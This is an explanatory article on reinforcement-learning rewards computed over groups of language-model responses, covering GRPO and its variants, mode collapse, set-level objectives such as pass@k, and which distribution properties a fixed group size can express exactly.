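# Rewards computed over groups of language-model responses: which properties of a policy they train and which they approximate

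## What does it mean to reward a group of responses instead of one?

Developers of large language models first train them on text, then use reinforcement learning. The model generates a response to a prompt, a checking program or a second model gives the response a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most such systems score each response separately. Some researchers instead score several responses together to train qualities that a single response cannot have: variety, a spread of opinions that mirrors a population, or equal treatment of similar requests.

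### Policies, rewards and advantages

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. Researchers call a model, viewed in this way, a policy, and write π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training, and the reward R(x, y) is the number that grades it. The usual goal, as Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set it out, is the policy with the highest expected reward, meaning the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses:

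J = E[R(x, y)]

Training approaches this goal in small steps, and the direction of each step comes from the policy gradient:

∇J = E[R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. So the algorithm samples a response, finds the change that would make that response more likely, and adjusts the parameters in that direction in proportion to the reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) states that the formula requires a reward with no explicit dependence on the model's parameters. A reward for correctly answering a sum meets this condition, because a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model produces it always or almost never.

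Steps based on raw rewards are noisy. If every response to an easy prompt scores between 8 and 10, the algorithm pushes all of them up, and the small differences that matter get lost in the luck of which responses came up. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline b, some estimate of the typical reward, and use the remainder, the advantage:

A = R(x, y) − b

A positive advantage raises the probability of the rollout, and a negative one lowers it. Subtracting b does not change the expected step if b does not depend on the response being graded. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so a constant push on every response cancels on average.

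### A property that no single answer has

Suppose a survey asks whether the city should ban cars from its centre, and 60% of people say yes and 40% say no. Simulating the survey with a language model requires a policy that produces "yes" with probability 0.6. A single rollout can't show whether the policy does this, because a "yes" could come from a policy that produces it 60% of the time, every time, or once in twenty tries. The split is a policy-level property, meaning it belongs to the distribution of responses. Even ten rollouts give only a rough estimate of it, since a policy at exactly 60/40 produces exactly six yeses in only about a quarter of groups of ten.

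Now let the developer reward each answer separately. Write p for the probability of yes, and r_yes and r_no for the rewards of the two answers. The expected reward is then

J(p) = p · r_yes + (1 − p) · r_no = r_no + p · (r_yes − r_no)

which is a straight line in p. If yes earns more, the line rises all the way to p = 1 and the best policy produces yes every time. If no earns more, the best policy always produces no. A 60/40 split is optimal only when the two rewards are equal, and in that case 50/50 and 100/0 are optimal as well. A model that starts at 90/10 then gets no push toward 60/40.

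Rewarding each response for matching a randomly drawn survey respondent doesn't train a policy to reproduce the 60/40 split. Suppose the developer draws a respondent for each rollout and gives a reward of 1 whenever the model's answer matches that person's. Yes then gets an average reward of 0.6 and no gets 0.4. A 60/40 policy matches its respondent 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a policy that always answers yes matches 60% of the time. The reward therefore favours a policy that never gives the minority answer, even though the average rewards match the population's split exactly.

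The argument holds for any number of answers. Expected reward is an average of the answers' rewards, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and an average cannot exceed its largest item, so some policy that always gives the same answer is optimal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, concluded that for whole responses, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They called this distribution collapse and pointed out that more thorough exploration during training would not prevent it. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, applied the same reasoning to single tokens. Their reward was the probability of each token under a fixed copy of the model that they had fine-tuned on good writing. The best policy for that reward chooses the copy's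 most probable token at every step, which makes open-ended writing formulaic.

Other goals are not linear. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard objective as the inner product of a distribution and a list of rewards, which means multiplying each probability by its reward and adding the results. Matching an expert's pattern of behaviour cannot be written this way, and neither can maximising entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads. The 60/40 target can't either, because whether one more "yes" is welcome depends on how many there already are.

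The straight line shows which policy is best but not how training moves toward it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the path for an idealised learner that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes. For the car question, their equation gives 2p(1 − p)(r_yes − r_no) as the rate of change of the log-odds of yes. Any gap between the rewards, however small, keeps pushing the odds in one direction.

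They also argue that equal rewards lead to collapse, but their equation only partly supports this. If "yes" and "no" earn the same reward and no other answer exists, both advantages are zero and the expected split doesn't change. But suppose a third answer, "don't know", earns 0 while "yes" and "no" earn 1, and the starting probabilities are 50% for "yes", 30% for "no" and 20% for "don't know". "Yes" and "no" then both have an advantage of 0.2, but "yes" comes up more often, so it receives a larger total update. The ratio of "yes" to "no" keeps rising as long as "don't know" has any probability.

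All this applies to reward alone. Adding a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training, makes the objective curved, so the best policy can spread its probability over several answers.

### Why anyone wants more than the best answer

For an arithmetic problem with one correct answer, the developer wants a policy that always gives the top-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues concede that a user may similarly want only the best output in translation and summarisation, but they add that a full distribution also lets developers measure how uncertain the model is.

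For other tasks, variety among responses is valuable in itself. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) lists creative writing and open conversation, where variety keeps people engaged, and scientific work, where several hypotheses may deserve attention at once. Variety also helps training, since a model that tries only one approach cannot discover a better one. A common test of variety is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent responses is correct. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies which found that, when k is large, models often score worse on pass@k after reinforcement learning than before it. A developer who can generate a hundred responses and check them may therefore be better off with the model from before reinforcement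 learning.

A group of responses represents differing opinions only if each opinion appears with the right frequency. Language models do this badly without special training, even when the prompt states the frequencies. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time and asked for one toss. The model gave heads a probability of 68%. It could usually identify the kind of distribution in a prompt and its parameters, so the error was in its sampling probabilities. The larger models they compared, also without special training, did no better on the kinds of distribution held out for testing.

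Judging whether a model is even-handed requires comparing its answers to different requests. Someone who reads only an essay in favour of a car ban can judge how good the essay is, but cannot tell whether the model would have written an equally good one against the ban.

### Four designs behind one word

Researchers use the word "group" for several training designs, and only some of these depart from the straight line.

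The group can be used solely to compute a baseline. Suppose a developer samples eight rollouts for a mathematics problem, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtracts the group's mean reward from each. If three of the eight are correct, each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, builds its advantages on this comparison. A rollout's advantage depends on the other rollouts in the group, but its reward does not. The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, although a baseline normally shouldn't depend on the response it is compared with. Han and Hu show that, relative to using the mean of the other rollouts, this only scales the step by (G − 1)/G for a group of G, and a slightly larger step size makes up for it. When the mean is only subtracted, the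 objective is therefore still the expected per-response reward, so this use of the group doesn't help the developer of the survey model get a 60/40 split.

A different design makes the reward itself depend on the other responses. In the method of Arabi and colleagues, a rollout receives twice the difference between the target share of its answer and the share of that answer among the other rollouts. If eight of ten rollouts for the car question answer yes and two answer no, each yes rollout has seven yeses among the nine others. That is above the 60% target, so it receives about −0.36, while each no rollout receives about +0.58. In a group with only four yeses, a yes rollout would receive about +0.53. The reward for the same answer to the same prompt changes sign between the two groups, so no fixed table of rewards for yes and no can describe it.

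Sinha and colleagues get a similar effect by dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group, so that common answers earn less. Under ideal conditions, with the true probabilities in place of group frequencies, training can come to rest at a policy whose probabilities are proportional to the original rewards. With average rewards of 0.6 for yes and 0.4 for no, the ordinary learner moved to all yes, but a learner trained this way can stay at 60% yes and 40% no. Rewards that depend on the group have become common enough that *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) sorts recent examples by how the responses interact.

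A developer can also give the whole set one score. For the same ten rollouts, this might be the negative of the gap between the observed 80% yes and the desired 60%, or −0.2. *Set Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamid, Orney and colleagues, defines this design strictly. A score on n responses counts as a set objective only if its expected value is not the expected value of some fixed per-response reward. The average reward of the set does not qualify, because its expected value is the expected reward of a single response. (The 2025 paper on polychromic objectives, by an overlapping team, still included the average as a special case.) The highest reward in the set does qualify, and for right-or-wrong answers it amounts to pass@k.

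Suppose we sample two rollouts on the car question and score the pair 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The expected score is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at 50/50, so a policy that always gives one answer now scores lowest. The polychromic objective of Hamid and colleagues multiplies a set's average reward by a measure of its diversity, so a set scores highly only if it contains successful responses and its responses differ.

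Giving the whole set a single score creates a problem that the other designs avoid, because every response receives the same reward. If an algorithm such as GRPO gives all ten rollouts −0.2 and then subtracts the group's mean, also −0.2, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The developer has to compare several sets with each other or find a way to divide the score among the responses.

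The group may also span several prompts. A developer could request one essay for the car ban and one against it, and reward the pair for being equally well argued. Or they could ask the survey question in two wordings and reward matching answers. The developer may assign the score to each response separately or to the pair as a whole. Either way, they have to sample from both prompts, because a model can write varied, well-written essays on each side and still write the weaker ones for the same side every time.

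## Does comparing responses within a group create a group objective?

GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the mean leaves expected reward as the objective. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective but adds no preference for varied answers. It changes how much weight each prompt gets in training, and when scores are noisy it can change which answer training favors.

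### How GRPO works

GRPO dates from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a 7-billion-parameter language model to solve mathematics problems. The usual algorithm at the time, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. That network is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. GRPO does without it and takes the baseline from the group. For each prompt, the algorithm goes through these steps:

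1. Sample G rollouts from the current policy. The DeepSeekMath team used 64.
2. Score each rollout.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score.
4. Divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the rollout's advantage, which applies to every token in it.
5. Update the model's parameters with these advantages.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to one formula:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

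Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and subtracting it leaves 0.75 for the correct rollout and −0.25 for each wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.433, gives advantages of about 1.73 and −0.58. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

Clipping and a penalty limit the update. Once the probability of a sampled response has risen or fallen by a set proportion, such as 20%, clipping stops the algorithm from pushing it further in that direction. The penalty discourages moving away from the reference model, and DeepSeekMath sets its weight, β, to 0.04. Many developers who train models to reason now switch this penalty off, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

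### Subtracting the mean only reduces noise

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a close relative of GRPO, subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward. *Back to Basics* (2024) applied this method to language models and credited it to Kool and colleagues (2019). In the example, the correct rollout gets 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong one gets 0 − 1/3, or about −0.33. These values are 4/3 of the 0.75 and −0.25 obtained with the full mean, as Han and Hu's factor of (G − 1)/G implies for a group of four. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, found the same factor in the objective. Without dividing by the standard deviation, and leaving the penalty aside, GRPO maximises 1 − 1/G times the new policy's gain in expected reward over the old policy.

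Comparing rollouts in pairs leads to the same place. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrote the leave-one-out gradient as an average over all pairs of rollouts in the group, where each pair contributes

½ (r_i − r_j) (∇ log π(y_i | x) − ∇ log π(y_j | x))

Each pair raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the gap between their rewards. The four rollouts above form six pairs. The three pairs that include the correct rollout each have a gap of 1, and the other three contribute nothing because their rewards are equal. The estimate averages these contributions over all the pairs in the sample, which makes it what statisticians call a U-statistic. The expected contribution of a single pair already equals the gradient of the expected reward, so using more pairs reduces the variance of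 the estimate without changing its expected value.

Group size is then a question of precision. Zhou and colleagues estimated gradients on 500 arithmetic questions with versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. With groups of eight, the error was already close to that of an ideal method that knows the policy's true average reward on each question. Larger groups still have a cost, because generating responses takes up most of the computation, and a developer who samples more rollouts per prompt can afford fewer prompts. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give the mean squared error for B prompts with G rollouts each:

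error = c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1))

The constant c₁ measures how much the ideal update differs from prompt to prompt, c₂ measures the noise from sampling responses, and c₃ measures the extra noise from estimating the baseline with a finite group. If the total number of rollouts BG is fixed, larger groups increase the first term, leave the second unchanged and reduce the third. The best group size is G = 1 + √(c₃/c₁).

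This number doesn't depend on the sampling budget, so Zhou and colleagues called the best group size universal. Their training runs support this only loosely. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint except the earliest, but most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant. On the harder MATH problems, with one run per setting, the best size was 64 for the two smaller budgets and 128 for the largest. Gong and colleagues found that the best size also varied between datasets and during training. Because the constants depend on the policy, which changes as it is trained, Gong and colleagues re-estimate the best size throughout training.

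None of this applies to a set-level reward, whose goal depends on the size of the set. Switching from pass@8 to pass@64 changes the goal, whereas subtracting the mean of 64 rewards instead of eight only reduces the noise.

### Dividing by the standard deviation shifts effort between prompts

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping the division in a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). The variant also drops a second division, by the length of each response. Dividing by length reinforces short correct responses more per token than long correct ones and penalizes long wrong responses less per token than short wrong ones, so wrong answers tend to grow longer. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions, ordinary GRPO kept lengthening responses even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO did not, and its wrong answers were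 much shorter. This distortion comes from the length of each single response and has nothing to do with the group.

The standard deviation does depend on the group. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, analyzed the effect of dividing by it when rewards are 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. If p is the policy's success rate on a prompt, the standard deviation in a large group is close to √(p(1 − p)). Clipping and the reference penalty aside, the update for a prompt has the same direction with or without the division, from wrong responses toward correct ones. The division only multiplies the prompt's weight by 1/√(p(1 − p)), changing it from p(1 − p) with mean subtraction alone to √(p(1 − p)).

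| Success rate on the prompt | Strength, mean subtraction only | Strength, with division | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes a prompt with a 1% success rate count five times as much as before, relative to a prompt that the model solves half the time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* describes this as a bias toward questions that are too easy or too hard. Prompts with the most evenly split results still get the largest updates, as the third column shows. The central claim of Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, is that for right-or-wrong rewards, the disagreement within a group sets the size of the update. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, Dr. GRPO does not, and a third variant, DAPO, discards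 the groups in which it is zero.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues also identified the objective that these weights imply. GRPO with large groups climbs

2 arcsin(√p)

whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), in place of p itself. Under this objective, raising the success rate on a hard prompt from 1% to 2% is worth about 0.083, and raising it from 50% to 51% on another prompt is worth about 0.020. Expected reward values the two gains equally. The difference matters because the same parameters serve every prompt, and progress on one prompt can slow progress on another.

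The division therefore turns expected reward, which is linear in p, into a nonlinear function of p. This function still increases all the way to p = 1, so for any single prompt the best policy is still one that is always correct. The formula also depends only on the total probability of success, so a policy that solves a problem by one method 60% of the time gets the same weight as one that solves it by six methods 10% of the time each. Within a group, every correct rollout gets the same advantage whichever method it uses.

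Dividing by the standard deviation causes no reweighting in groups of two with right-or-wrong rewards. If one rollout is correct and the other wrong, the standard deviation is always 0.5, so dividing by it doubles every update, whatever the success rate.

### Noisy scores can change which answer wins

Groups of two behave differently when rewards take more than two values. The standard deviation of two rewards is half the gap between them, so the better rollout gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the size of the gap. Vojnovic and Yun show that training on pairs therefore maximises the probability of winning a comparison. In very large groups, the mean and standard deviation approach fixed values for the current policy, and training follows each answer's average reward, rescaled.

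If each answer always earns the same reward, the highest-scoring answer is best by both measures. But an answer's reward can vary, because a judging model may grade the same answer differently on different occasions, and two responses may reach the same answer through better or worse reasoning.

Suppose answer A always scores 0.6, while answer B scores 1 with probability 0.45 and 0.5 otherwise. B has the higher average, 0.725, so a policy that maximises expected reward always gives B. In a group of one A and one B, the higher score gets an advantage of +1 and the lower gets −1. A scores higher 55% of the time, so its expected advantage is 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.10, and B's is −0.10. Two As always tie, and the advantages of two Bs cancel out on average. Training therefore moves the policy toward A, the answer with the lower average reward.

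The direction of training depends on group size. For a policy that gives A and B equally often, the expected advantage of A is about +0.01 in groups of three. In groups of four it is about −0.04, so training moves toward B. With the division, group size can therefore affect the goal as well as the precision.

Even this departure from expected reward does little to make responses more varied. In the example, training on pairs without a reference penalty ends with A every time. The outcome can differ if noisy scores form a cycle, so that A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. No single answer then beats both of the others, and the only equilibrium is a mixture of the three. But the proportions of that mixture depend on the win rates the noisy scores happen to produce, so a developer who wants a 60/40 split has no reason to expect training to produce it.

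### The reference penalty gives a different mixture from RLHF

With a reference penalty, the final policy can keep some probability on several answers. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains on a reward model fitted to people's preferences, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π_ref is the reference model. Vojnovic and Yun point out that this is logarithmic pooling, a standard way to merge two opinions by taking a weighted geometric average of their probabilities. One opinion here is the reference model and the other is the reward. For GRPO they derive a different condition on the policy at which training comes to rest:

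π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) / (1 − a(y)/β)

Here a(y) is the expected advantage of response y in a group that the final policy itself generates.

Part of the difference arises because the advantage replaces the raw reward with a standardised comparison, and the rest comes from how GRPO computes the penalty. The DeepSeekMath team intended the penalty to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the policy to the reference, which measures how far apart two distributions are and depends on their order. Vojnovic and Yun found that, once training has converged, the penalty's gradient matches that of the divergence taken in the opposite order. Correcting only the penalty restores logarithmic pooling, with the expected advantage in place of the reward. Also removing the division by the standard deviation gives essentially the RLHF result.

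The two formulas can give very different policies when answers have nearly equal rewards. Take two answers with fixed rewards of 0.501 and 0.499, a reference model that gives each half the time, and β = 0.04. RLHF moves the policy to about 51/49. Under GRPO with large groups, the policy gives the better answer at least 99.8% of the time, by Vojnovic and Yun's lower bound of 1/(1 + β²). The standard deviation shrinks along with the gap between the rewards, so dividing by it makes the advantages as large as they would be for a wide gap. A developer who relied on nearly equal rewards to keep a survey model near an even split would instead get a model that almost always gives the same answer.

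The probabilities are just as uneven in the noisy example. With the same β and even reference model, the equations give A a probability of about 84% for groups of two and B a probability of about 96% for very large groups.

Vojnovic and Yun interpret dividing the reward term by the standard deviation σ as a change in the strength of the penalty. It has the same effect as leaving the reward term undivided and changing the penalty weight from β to βσ. For right-or-wrong rewards and β = 0.04, the effective weight is 0.02 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.004 when it succeeds 99% of the time. The penalty for departing from the reference model therefore weakens as the policy concentrates on the rewarded answers.

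Responses that always earn the same reward have the same expected advantage, so GRPO's formula multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. In this idealised setting, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If the reference model gave one correct proof ten times as often as another, the final policy does too.

### Why models often become less varied under GRPO

Actual training often leaves less variety than that. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO on about 9,600 mathematical statements. The model wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step, so a wrong proof could not earn a reward by looking convincing. On 200 held-out theorems, training clearly raised the chance of finding a proof when the model had between one and 16 attempts. The benefit shrank with more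 attempts, and with hundreds of attempts the trained model did worse than the original model.

To see why, He and colleagues ranked the sampled proofs for each theorem by their probability under the original model and checked which ones training had made more likely. Correct proofs that were already probable usually became more likely, but the least probable correct proofs almost never did. They called this pattern rank bias.

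Those rare proofs matter most for pass@k at large k. If a model proves a theorem half the time, it will almost surely succeed at least once in 512 attempts, so further training can barely improve pass@512. If it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average, pass@512 is about 63%. Making its correct proofs 20% more likely raises pass@512 to about 70%, but raises the chance of success on a single attempt only from 0.20% to 0.23%.

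*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical explanation with two parts. The first is selection bias, which comes from finite sampling. A correct response can earn a reward only if it is sampled, and more probable responses are sampled more often. If one correct proof has a probability of 10% and another 0.1%, then 32 rollouts include the first about 97% of the time and the second about 3% of the time.

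The second part of their explanation, reinforcement bias, is that a correct response gains probability in proportion to its initial probability. This is true, but it explains less than they claim. If the probabilities of all correct responses grow by the same factor, the more common responses gain more in absolute terms, but the proportions among the correct responses stay the same. Gai and colleagues measure variety by how evenly probability is spread over the correct responses, which this growth doesn't change, so the loss of variety in their model has to come from selection.

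Their proofs concern expected reward with a reference penalty and don't involve comparisons within a group. An algorithm that took its baseline from a separate network would miss rare proofs in the same way. The learner of Sinha and colleagues, which had no groups, also favoured the more common of two equally rewarded answers as long as some worse answer remained. These results suggest that comparing responses within a group doesn't cause the narrowing, although it doesn't prevent it.

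He and colleagues also doubt that GRPO's objective is the cause. In that objective, raising a rare proof's probability by 20% counts as much as raising a common proof's by 20%, though the absolute increase is much smaller. They suspect the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. Developers usually make one update per batch of rollouts. When He and colleagues made two or three, performance with many attempts improved. They attribute this to the first update pushing the common proofs to the clipping limit, so that later updates act mainly on the rare proofs. The extra updates slow training considerably and can make it unstable.

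During a single pass through the training theorems, with 32 attempts at each, the untrained model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO 7,860, and GRPO with two updates per batch 8,008. Each theorem was new to the model when it attempted it, so these gains reflect more than memorised proofs. Ordinary GRPO was still ahead of the untrained model at 32 attempts, and the harm appeared only with many more. He and colleagues also made the reference penalty five times as strong in the runs with extra updates, so the difference between one update and two can't be attributed to the extra update alone. They report that the stronger penalty helped to stop performance with many attempts from getting worse, but did not improve it much by itself.

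The narrowing also seems to come mainly from rewarding correct responses and less from punishing wrong ones. *CoRPO* (2025) cites experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which training only on penalties for wrong answers improved pass@k at every k, while training only on rewards for correct answers reduced diversity. This fits the analysis of Gai and colleagues, in which training most strongly suppresses the most probable wrong responses and so spreads the remaining errors more evenly.

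GRPO can't separate the two kinds of training when scores are graded. If four failed attempts earn partial credit of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, the first is above the group's mean of 0.1, so it gets a positive advantage. *CoRPO* argues that reinforcing failed attempts in this way makes the policy settle too early on a narrow set of responses.

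## Which properties can a reward on n samples express exactly?

When a question has a finite list of possible answers, the expected value of a score on n independent responses is a polynomial of degree n or lower in the answer probabilities. A developer can obtain any such polynomial by choosing the right score. Pass@k and the squared distance from a 60/40 split are polynomials, so a large enough group can express them exactly. Entropy and total variation distance are not polynomials, so a finite group can only approximate them. Even when some score expresses a property exactly, the most obvious score may not. For example, rewarding groups of four for having close to 70% yeses trains the policy to answer yes 77% of the time.

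### Why the expected score is a polynomial

Suppose a model answers the car question three times, with probability p of yes each time, and the group scores 1 if exactly two answers are yes and 0 otherwise. Two yeses and a no can come in three orders, each with probability p²(1 − p), so the expected score is 3p²(1 − p). For any other way of scoring three responses, the expected score is still the sum of each possible sequence's probability times its score. Each probability is a product of three factors, each p or 1 − p, so the expected score contains no power of p higher than p³.

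With more than two answers, write p(y) for the probability of answer y and s for the score. Then

E[s] = Σ s(y₁, …, yₙ) · p(y₁) · p(y₂) · … · p(yₙ)

where the sum runs over every possible list of n answers. Each term multiplies n probabilities, so the total is a polynomial of degree n or lower.

Conversely, every polynomial of degree n or lower in the response probabilities is the expected value of some score on n responses. For example, to obtain p(a)² · p(b), the developer can give a score of 1 when the first two responses are a and the third is b, and 0 otherwise. Every such polynomial is a weighted sum of products like this one, so the same weighted sum of scores has that polynomial as its expected value. If the order of the responses shouldn't matter, the developer can average the score over all orders without changing the expected value.

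Statisticians call this problem unbiased estimation, which means finding a function of a sample whose average equals some property of the distribution, whatever the distribution is. Halmos (1946), in *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for such a function to exist. He also proved that only one unbiased estimate does not depend on the order of the observations, and that it has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate. Hoeffding (1948), in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, studied estimates made by applying a function of m observations to every choice of m different observations and averaging the results. These are the U-statistics that Zhou and colleagues recognised in GRPO's gradient. Ferguson (2005), in the lecture notes *U-Statistics*, defines the degree of a property as the smallest sample size that allows an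 unbiased estimate of it. For a finite list of answers, this is the degree of the polynomial once it has been simplified as far as possible using the fact that the probabilities sum to one.

A per-response reward has degree one, which is the straight line of the car question. The set objectives of Hamid and colleagues, whose expected value no fixed per-response reward can reproduce, are the polynomials of degree two or more. Several properties that developers care about are among them:

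| Property | Formula | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Collision probability | Σ p(y)² | 2 |
| Squared MMD from a target q, exact-match answers | Σ (p(y) − q(y))² | 2 |
| Pass@k, for success rate p | 1 − (1 − p)^k | k |
| Expected highest reward among k responses | depends on the rewards | k |
| Expected number of distinct answers among k responses | Σ [1 − (1 − p(y))^k] | at most k |

If a pair of responses scores 1 when their answers match and 0 otherwise, its expected score is the collision probability. A group of k responses can be scored by its highest reward or by its number of different answers. Squared MMD accounts for similar answers by weighting each product of two probabilities by the similarity of the two answers, so it still needs only two responses.

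For numerical answers such as ratings from 1 to 5, an unbiased estimate of the variance needs two responses, and one of the third central moment, which reflects how lopsided the ratings are, needs three. This follows from Halmos's theorem, which *On a Theorem of Halmos Concerning Unbiased Estimation of Moments* restates. For a broad class of distributions, a central moment of order m has an unbiased estimate only if the sample has at least m observations.

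### Properties beyond any fixed group size

A polynomial has no jumps or corners, and both its value and its slope stay finite when probabilities run from 0 to 1. Many familiar measures fail one of these conditions:

- The log-likelihood, log p, falls without limit as p approaches zero.
- Entropy stays finite, but its slope becomes infinite as the probability of an answer approaches zero. The KL divergence also contains logarithms of the policy's probabilities, whichever of the two distributions comes first.
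- Total variation distance has a corner where the policy matches the target.
- Whether the policy can ever give a certain answer is a yes-or-no property that jumps as soon as the probability leaves zero.

For the last of these, a group shows only whether the answer appears among its samples. If it doesn't appear, we can't tell from the group whether the policy gives that answer rarely or never.

One of two ways around the limit is to use the probability that a language model computes for its own response. The average of −log π(y | x) over the model's responses is exactly the entropy, and KL penalties rely on similar calculations. But −log π(y | x) changes with the model's parameters, so it isn't a fixed score. It also describes whole responses, not final answers. If a model reasons before it says yes, the probability of yes is a sum over every line of reasoning that ends in yes, and there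 are too many to add up.

The other way is to let the number of responses vary. Suppose a developer samples until the first correct response, on attempt r, and gives the score −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(r − 1)), or 0 if the first attempt succeeds. The expected score is exactly log p. This takes an average of 1/p attempts, with no upper limit, so the hardest prompts need the most attempts on average.

When the group size is fixed, the expected reward can match a property only as closely as a polynomial can. *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) shows that, for a class of entropy estimates that includes the usual ones, the expected estimate is a sum of polynomials, and the bias is the gap between that sum and the entropy. The plug-in estimate, which puts the group's frequencies into the entropy formula, is too low on average unless the policy always gives the same answer.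 In large groups of size G with m possible answers, the shortfall is about (m − 1)/(2G).

For a policy that says yes half the time, the true entropy is 0.693, and the plug-in estimate from groups of eight averages 0.626. The error is much larger when a policy spreads over many answers, because the plug-in entropy of eight responses can't exceed log 8, or 2.08. The estimate averages about 2.03 for a policy that spreads evenly over 100 answers and about 2.07 for one that spreads evenly over 1,000, although their true entropies are 4.6 and 6.9. A reward for plug-in entropy in groups of eight therefore provides almost no incentive to spread from 100 answers to 1,000.

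### Scoring the policy or averaging the scores of its samples

The entropy example involves two different quantities. One is the score of the policy's distribution, and the other is the average score of the samples that the policy produces. Mutti and colleagues call these the infinite-trials and finite-trials objectives:

F(E[d]) and E[F(d)]

where d is the list of frequencies in one sample and F is the function that scores it. If F is linear, as with ordinary rewards, the two are equal. For entropy, KL divergence and distance from an expert's behaviour, they differ. A single response always has an entropy of zero, for instance, however varied the policy is.

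By Jensen's inequality, the average score across groups of samples is at least the score of the policy's average when the scoring function is convex, as squared distance is. A policy that says yes 60% of the time has a squared distance of zero from a 60% target, but groups of ten samples from it have an average squared distance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.024.

Mutti and colleagues proved that optimising one objective in place of the other worsens the result by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of trials. Their proof assumes that F has a bounded slope, so it does not cover entropy when probabilities are near zero.

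The real goal may be either of the two objectives, depending on the use. Mutti and colleagues criticised the common practice of optimising the infinite-trials objective for cases such as a trading strategy that runs once or a robot that gets one attempt. For a simulated survey, the infinite-trials objective is usually the real goal, because the survey's users care about the policy's distribution and the finite group is only a means of training it.

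### How a plug-in score misses its target

Suppose the target share of yes is q and a group of G rollouts contains K yeses. The obvious reward for the group is the negative squared error, −(K/G − q)². This is a plug-in score, and its expected value is

−(p − q)² − p(1 − p)/G

The first part is the intended objective. The second is the variance of the sample share, which acts as a penalty on policies that mix their answers. Setting the slope to zero gives the best policy:

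p* = (q − 1/(2G)) / (1 − 1/G)

If the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, the best policy is 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The formula multiplies the target's distance from 0.5 by G/(G − 1), so majorities become larger and minorities smaller.

| Group size | Best policy for a 70% target | Best policy for a 10% target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0% |
| 4 | 76.7% | 0% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 4.3% |
| 16 | 71.3% | 7.3% |
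| 64 | 70.3% | 9.4% |

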